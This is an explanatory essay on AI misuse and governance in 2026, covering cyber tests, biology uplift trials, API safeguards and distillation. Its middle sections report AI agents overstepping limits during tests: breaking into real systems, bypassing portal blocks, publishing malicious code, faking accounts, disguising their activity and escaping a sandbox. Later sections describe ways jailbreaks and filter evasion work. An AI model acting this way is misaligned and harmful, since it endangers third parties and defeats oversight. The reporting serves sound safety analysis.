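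The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for an intrusion, and one of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In other respects the test was hard. The models had no human help, and Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they had no internet access either.

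These advantages make the absolute success rate a poor guide to real attacks, but they don't explain the difference between the models. AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range, also without its safeguards, and it failed every time. With deployment conditions roughly constant, only the more capable models succeeded. The number of runs is small, so 12 successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, though that would still be far better than a model that never succeeded.

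The security company Irregular also found this pattern, using different tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

### Why attacks can improve suddenly

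Small differences in a model's reliability at each step make a large difference to how often it completes a long attack. If an attack takes n steps in a row and the model succeeds at each with probability p, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. For a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes about 19% of its attempts. At 98% per step it finishes about 52%, and at 99% about 72%.

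Real attacks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because an agent can retry a step or find another route. But the arithmetic helps explain how modest progress on each step can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Persuasion has no similar chain of steps, and a slightly better argument moves opinion slightly further.

Reliability also matters more in a real network than in a simulation. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt needs about three attempts on average, and each failure may alert the victim. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

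### From a successful test to a real attack

To repeat the Zero Energy result against a real company, an attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, gain initial access to the network and avoid its defenders. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. They might give a novice a new ability but mainly save an expert time.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points can be true, because a well-staffed bank may notice an agent that a small firm with old software would miss.

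Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. If a company takes a week to install a fix, an agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours could make about ten complete attempts before the fix is in place. Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses first, but this helps only if they can repair them at a similar pace.

AISI considers its results a minimum for what the models can do, since they could do better with more money, better supporting software or human guidance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration since April will slow. The newspaper also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These incidents show that attackers use AI, but not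 how much of the damage depended on the newest capabilities.

### Can a model teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

In biology, the main worry is that a model could help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. In December 2025, the UK government said in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that advanced models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The announcement did not quantify that help.

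A model's high test score doesn't show whether novices can use its knowledge. They have to ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out physical procedures that experienced scientists learn partly by practice. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by randomly assigning novices to work with or without it, then comparing how many in each group complete the same task.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studies biology tasks that people do on a computer and that draw on "dual-use" knowledge, meaning knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically completed one longer task each that involved writing code or directing an agent. None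 of the tasks required handling a sample, so even a large improvement on them would not show whether the same people could do the work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how AI affects novices' performance in dual-use synthetic biology. Participants worked in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which participants had used AI, and independent judges assessed the work. The few earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only a short period.

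Small trials provide very little evidence on this question. Suppose three of five novices succeed with AI and one of five succeeds without it. The success rate is three times as high with AI, but if AI made no difference, chance would still put at least three of the four successes in the AI group about one time in four.

Even a larger trial could easily miss an important effect if the procedure has many steps. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that novices have a 50% chance of completing each of five laboratory steps. Only about 3% would finish all five. If AI raised the success rate at each step to 60%, nearly 8% would finish. The completion rate would more than double, but in a trial with 50 people in each group, that would mean roughly two finishers without AI and four with it. The same problem affects any study of a task that most beginners fail. When the task has several steps, researchers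 need to report success at each step as well as at the end.

This evidence is also limited by its age. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, before any model had completed even AISI's weakly defended network, so it can't set an upper limit on how much the models of December 2026 could help a novice. It is better evidence of how hard it is to turn written advice into physical work, which may change more slowly than the models do.

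### Skill, materials and reach

How much harm a more capable model adds depends on whether people previously lacked the skill to cause it. In hacking they often did, and little else stands in their way, since the tools are software, the target is already online, and an agent can do much of the work itself. Once a criminal has a foothold and a way around the safeguards, a more capable model raises the chance of success, and defenders are the main remaining obstacle.

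A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and someone who can use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of having enough skill and a 5% chance of obtaining the materials. If those chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 0.5% of the time. Perfect instruction from AI could raise that to at most 5%, while halving the chance of obtaining the materials would halve the risk at any level of skill. Screening purchases, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, could therefore remain useful even if models keep improving. Capability would still matter, because a tenfold rise in the chance of an attack that might kill millions would be very serious.

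Political persuasion is usually limited by reach. An AI system has to get the attention of millions of voters, and the effect has to last until they vote. A fraudster can contact victims directly and needs only a few to believe the story. The same improvement in persuasive skill could therefore have little effect on an election but a large effect on the people a fraudster contacts.

These limits can shift as products change. A chatbot that waits for questions has less reach than an agent that can start conversations through someone's email or social media accounts. In biology, a laboratory that runs experiments to order could replace the hands-on skill a novice lacks, and preventing harm would then depend more on whoever checks the orders.

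## Can a model do harm before it is released?

A model can do harm before any outsider can use it. In 2026, models broke into or attacked real systems while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI were testing them. The people affected had not signed up for anything, and no customer had asked for an attack. Identity checks or a better chatbot design would not have protected them. The calculations for misuse and for accidents miss this kind of harm because both multiply by the number of users.

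If harm can start inside a laboratory, limits on customers and products can't be enough to prevent it. However, a company's use of its own model, known as internal deployment, is still a form of deployment, in which staff decide which tools the model gets, whether it can reach the internet and which safeguards are on. The possibility of harm before release therefore doesn't settle the debate in favour of limiting capability.

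### Rules that begin at release

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticised a common kind of policy proposal three years before these incidents, in which a company builds an AI system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits cars, because a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road. Korzekwa gives two reasons why it fails for advanced AI.

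Tests of a finished system may not predict how it will behave later. In one example, people trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by giving it feedback on what they saw. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another, a researcher removed simulated organisms that copied themselves too quickly in a test environment. The survivors had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they were in that environment.

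His other reason is that advanced AI can do harm during development. It might reach outside systems through the internet, exploit a flaw in the hardware or manipulate the people building it. An evaluation at the end of development comes too late to prevent any of this.

Korzekwa accepts that product rules could be useful alongside other measures, and he doesn't propose a replacement. Other industries have rules that apply before a product goes on sale, such as those for drug trials and chemical plants. His argument therefore counts against rules that begin at release, but not against rules about how companies use and test their models.

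Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A rule that takes effect at release does not limit a company that keeps a model for itself, even if the company runs thousands of agents on it, so some proposals would require testing before internal use.

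### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an internal model on research questions, including one about public spending on medicine. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent found a way around the blocks and opened files that were not public.

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, these files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal contains no individual's private or financial data. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent may also have written files to an internal server, a possibility still under investigation in September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that three other Australian agencies may have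 been affected.

The known harm was small, but the case is important because nobody had told the agent to break into anything, whereas the Anthropic and AISI incidents all began with an instruction to attack a simulated target. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has explained exactly how the agent got in, so it is hard to judge how much skill the breach required.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Users of a public chatbot can complain or publish what they saw when it misbehaves, but outsiders may learn about a failure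 in internal use only if the company finds it and tells them.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three.

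The setup was similar each time. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that it puts on released models, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability.

| Model | What it did | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
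|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access; Anthropic's first assessment rated it no worse than the other cases | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
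| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 took the most elaborate steps. In the exercise, a fictional company's instructions for new staff included installing a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account, and first tried to find money for a phone number to register the address, but then found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour.

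Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic found these first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. They involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A small trial would probably miss behaviour that rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to see it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious as the four. Internal monitoring also has weaknesses, and both Anthropic and OpenAI found these break-ins only when they reviewed old records.

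### Fake accounts in a UK government test

Kumari notes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that a small group of approved organisations already had access to Mythos 5, so AISI's incident in July was not strictly a case of harm before release. But AISI was testing a version with the cyber filters off, which was not on sale.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed the exercise and then detected that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It misidentified a real project there as part of its target, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

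Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected it, the model created fake accounts and used them to vouch for the code. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended at its time limit. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same exercise found and used them.

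AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several attempts nearly succeeded. It said that human vigilance had stopped them and that no technical barrier would have done so reliably. A less careful maintainer could have approved the code and passed it on to everyone who used the project.

### Reckless models or faulty tests?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Several facts support this reading. Anthropic had given the models false information about their surroundings and no limits on where to search. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents, so in this respect the tests were more dangerous than the public product.

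AISI's setup also contributed. Its instructions did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also went outside the exercise in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and described its models' behaviour as misaligned. It found biased reasoning, meaning that a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that it was willing to do harm to finish a task. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from the PyPI incident one at a time, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

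Differences between models in AISI's exercise also suggest that the setup was only part of the cause. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. AISI had routinely given models open internet access in its cyber tests, and said it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models became more capable.

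Another OpenAI incident is the clearest evidence against blaming the setup alone. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, although nobody had left a connection open for them. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What happened when researchers warned the model

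To see whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, AISI replayed the GitHub incident with a summary of the model's actions up to that point. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether attacking would be harmful, it often agreed but attacked anyway when they let it continue.

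Anthropic's replays had more mixed results. Without a warning, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

Kumari reports that AISI also told the model its actions could cause harm, so it isn't clear why the two sets of replays differ. Timing clearly mattered in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that clear instructions at the start can prevent much of this behaviour but that a correction halfway through is unreliable. This is a serious problem for agents that work unsupervised for hours, because evidence that something is wrong may appear only after they have started.

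More capable models aren't consistently more reckless. In Anthropic's replays, three other models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI found the opposite trend at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Training can therefore make a stronger model more or less careful, while capability affects how much damage it can do when it is careless.

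XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. If the models behave better only when they notice a test, the improvement may not carry over to real work. Korzekwa's simulated organisms survived their test in much the same way.

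For Anthropic's four incidents, fixing the setup would have been more effective than changing the model. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 might have reduced the chance of an attack by more than half, but Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four. AISI (2026) also holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But isolation works only if people set it up correctly and the software has no flaw that the model can exploit. OpenAI's models found such a flaw, and the Medicare agent's research required access to real websites.

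## What does offering a model only through an API control?

A company that wants outsiders to use its model can't isolate it, but an API lets the company check each request and refuse to serve a customer. How much harm this prevents depends on which checks the company runs and how easily people get around them.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it for disinformation or phishing. It published a small version with 124 million parameters immediately, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. This gave researchers time to study each version before a stronger one came out.

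The delay could not last, because other groups were learning to build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Readers gave the largest version's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it. This was an early test of marginal risk, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn any of the published versions if the test had been wrong.

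In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research. The model was so large that few smaller organisations could have run it. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse, which mattered because it could not predict how people would use GPT-3. OpenAI thought it safer to start with a few customers and expand access gradually than to publish a model it could never take back.

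Early on, OpenAI admitted customers to a private trial and reviewed every application before it went live. It asked who the end users were, how freely they could generate text and what the developer would do about misuse.

Because OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API, it could change its controls as it learned how people misused the model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), written after two years of API access, reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot study found that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking.

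By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list for its API, so anyone in a supported country could sign up quickly. It said it had become more confident that it could detect misuse and respond. OpenAI was therefore relying less on choosing customers beforehand and more on catching those who misused the API later.

### The theory of structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, wrote that a developer who releases a model this way must restrict how people use it and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by altering the model or building their own version.

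Restrictions on use can be part of the software or part of the procedure for getting access. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to use its model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical texts from the training data, which would also make the model less useful to a medical student. Or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. An API makes this option practical, because customers have to log in and the developer can see what they do.

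Shevlane doesn't count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at producing disinformation, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. He also cites Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, which researchers published without the code that turned its output into words because they worried it would write offensive text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction, so this release didn't separate good uses from bad ones either.

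An API also helps with harms that nobody foresees, because the developer can withdraw the model when they appear. Shevlane values this power because a new technology is often too widespread to change by the time its effects are clear.

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power, including the power to favour their own commercial interests. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. This answers the objection only if someone outside the company actually sets rules, and in 2020 OpenAI decided for itself which uses of GPT-3 to allow. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly, since an employer can use a downloaded surveillance system on staff who have no way to use it on their employer.

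### Checks before the first request

An API provider asks new customers for their identity and a means of payment. This discourages people who don't want to be traced and lets the provider refuse customers from particular countries, but it doesn't stop someone with a false name and a stolen card. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a researcher in an unsupported region who used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on bird flu. The researcher connected through rented servers in the United States and registered with an automatically generated username.

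Providers can ask for stronger proof of identity from customers they have more reason to doubt. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic may now require identity verification for accounts from countries where it restricts access, including China, Russia and Iran.

Customers must also accept terms of use, which give the provider grounds to close an account but don't prevent misuse by themselves. Enforcing the terms can cost the provider revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The figure shows that a provider has a financial reason to be lenient, though not every broken rule leads to harm.

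Usage tiers limit how many requests a customer can send, and some providers reserve their strongest models for vetted customers. A request limit slows a spammer with one account, but an organisation can get around it by using thousands. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had used 5,380 false accounts and sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is fewer than many honest customers send in an hour.

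### Checks while the model answers

An input filter, often a small AI model trained for the purpose, reads each request before the main model does. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*.

Filters have more trouble with disguised requests and with projects split into harmless-looking parts. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write software for guided weapons, spreading the work over separate conversations so that no single request revealed the whole plan. Claude's safeguards blocked some requests and missed others. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group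 produced a working weapon.

False alarms limit how many subjects a filter can cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Customers would not accept that for everyday work, so a provider has to apply a strict filter only to a few dangerous subjects or make it far more accurate.

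Anthropic's biology filter is narrow for a related reason. It is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could kill many people. Two other researchers used Claude to design and study toxins in projects that could lead to painkillers or poisons, with little interference from the filter. Anthropic says it intended this, since a filter can't reliably distinguish scientists who want painkillers from those who want poisons.

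A request that passes the filter reaches the model, which may refuse it. Trained refusals cover far more subjects than a filter can, and the model can consider the whole conversation. But jailbreaks are designed to defeat these refusals, and when a criminal makes an ordinary-looking request for an email, the model still lacks the context that would reveal its purpose.

An output filter then checks the answer before the customer sees it. It can stop a harmful answer even if a new kind of jailbreak produced it, because the harmful content still appears in the answer. An attacker may get around the filter by having the model answer in code or in an unusual format that the filter can't interpret.

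### Checks after the answer

Providers log requests and answers so that investigators can look for patterns later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations are probably collecting answers to train another model. Shared payment methods and matching schedules help investigators link the accounts.

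Once investigators find a harmful account, the provider can suspend it. OpenAI (2024) describes working with Microsoft to cut off several groups of state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not have done this if it had published the weights.

Suspending a customer's account doesn't undo the help they have already received. Unwire.hk describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards from the country's three mobile networks. The system bypasses a legal requirement for a court warrant before obtaining certain records. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system runs on a local model, so it doesn't need Claude.

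Providers also update their safeguards as people find ways around them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. Some fixes could therefore come later than necessary.

People may also switch to another model when one is updated. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked that kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the models' help was mostly clerical. If so, the filters did some good by keeping the researcher away from the models that could have helped most, even though they didn't end the project.

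### Four models, four sets of safeguards

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards on four companies' leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

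The researchers then collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from publications and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers tried the attacks on a few requests first, then tested those that did well on larger sets. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Such a jailbreak is much more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single answer, because a long project needs many answers.

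| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

Costs also varied by domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports a lowest cost of $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5.

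All four companies offered their models through APIs, but the cost of a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold. An API makes strong safeguards possible, but the company still has to build the filters and keep improving them. Timm and colleagues think the two strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered defences, in which one safeguard can stop what another misses. They say other developers could do the same with methods that are already public. They also recommend monitoring a model's written reasoning and internal activity, which are harder for an attacker to disguise than the final answer.

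The results also suggest that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model harder to jailbreak. Xander Davies of the UK's AISI reports in a talk for FAR.AI that differences in capability test scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, he credits engineering effort instead. Grok's history fits this. Testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four domains.

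Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend, not a price at which the safeguards fail. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The dollar figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

FAR.AI's test left out some of the strongest methods, which repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's answers. Davies reports that his team broke every system it tested, although the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A patient expert might therefore still get through safeguards that resisted all 1,500 attacks. FAR.AI also tested only chat requests, not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Its automated grading missed nearly a quarter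 of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, so the weaker models may be easier to break than the table shows.

The risk to society depends most on the weakest safeguards. An attacker who would accept any of the four models can pay $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards for theirs. Some people already switch between models automatically. The chikungunya request came through a reseller whose software sent prompts to a more permissive model when Claude refused them. Strong safeguards on one model still help if that model is clearly better than the alternatives, because the attacker then has to settle for less capable help.

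### Harm before a ban

Companies publish threat reports on the misuse they have found. They show that API controls catch serious criminals, often after the damage has begun.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by developing malware. Anthropic rated 33% of the cases in the first half of the period as medium or high risk, and 56% in the second half. More of the later users wanted help moving through a network they had already entered. Attackers may have become more ambitious, but Anthropic may also have got better at finding the dangerous ones. It studied only accounts for which it had enough detail, and the number of attackers it missed is unknown.

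Anthropic's September report describes what some groups did before the company stopped them. Several suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another case, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking spy, whose methods match those of a known state-backed group, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

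A daily account review would come too late to stop a three-hour attack. Filters that run during the conversation have a better chance, but they have to distinguish a break-in from authorised security testing. These thefts might still have happened without Claude's help, since ShinyHunters and similar groups stole data long before they had AI. Anthropic believes AI let them work faster and against more victims, but it has no comparison group to measure the effect.

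The attackers in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It would expect this if their additional safeguards worked, and the finding is consistent with Fable 5's result in the FAR.AI test. But Mythos was never generally available, and attackers may have had little reason to try to get past stronger safeguards while Opus was good enough.

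### Stolen and resold access

A customer's software proves its identity to an API with a key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests as that customer. Developers sometimes accidentally leave keys in published code or mobile apps, and criminals search for them there.

A stolen key defeats several controls at once. The account belongs to a real customer who has passed the identity check and pays the bill. The thief's requests are mixed with the owner's, which makes the account's history harder to interpret. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political motives attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker switched between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three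 weeks to attack other organisations.

Some people buy access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk or collect stolen API keys and sell access to customers the provider would refuse. Anthropic traced one grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An account's history is less informative when a dozen strangers share the account, and a ban affects all of them without identifying any.

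Buyers take risks as well. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, then stole their login details and sold those to other resellers.

Criminals have also attacked AI companies' suppliers. A Russian-speaking group tricked one supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several AI providers, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic did not keep control of its customers' keys, but every attempt to reach the model failed, and the group never entered Anthropic's own systems.

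### Copying a model through its answers

Shevlane's second requirement, that users can't reproduce the model, has proved hard to meet. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also do it through an API without seeing the weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts. Its September report gave much larger figures and named more companies. The table combines Anthropic's February disclosure with the September figures that unwire.hk reports; all the figures are minimums.

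| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |

Closing accounts has been a weak defence. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Z.ai first collected examples of Claude Fable's hacking skills, then moved to the older Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections.

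The figures come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. China's foreign ministry called similar accusations by US agencies groundless. Anthropic has also been accused of copying, and paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a competitor learned from them. A model trained on another's answers doesn't become an exact copy, and the Chinese companies also do their own research.

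A model trained on another model's outputs can learn useful skills without learning to refuse harmful requests. Its owner can then offer it with weaker safeguards or let anyone download it, and the original provider can't intervene. Anthropic has responded by showing customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which is especially valuable for training. This makes copying less useful, but it also gives honest developers less information about how Claude reached an answer.

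### Requests that the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of their requests or the answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want this. A filter can still check a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the request or the answer afterwards.

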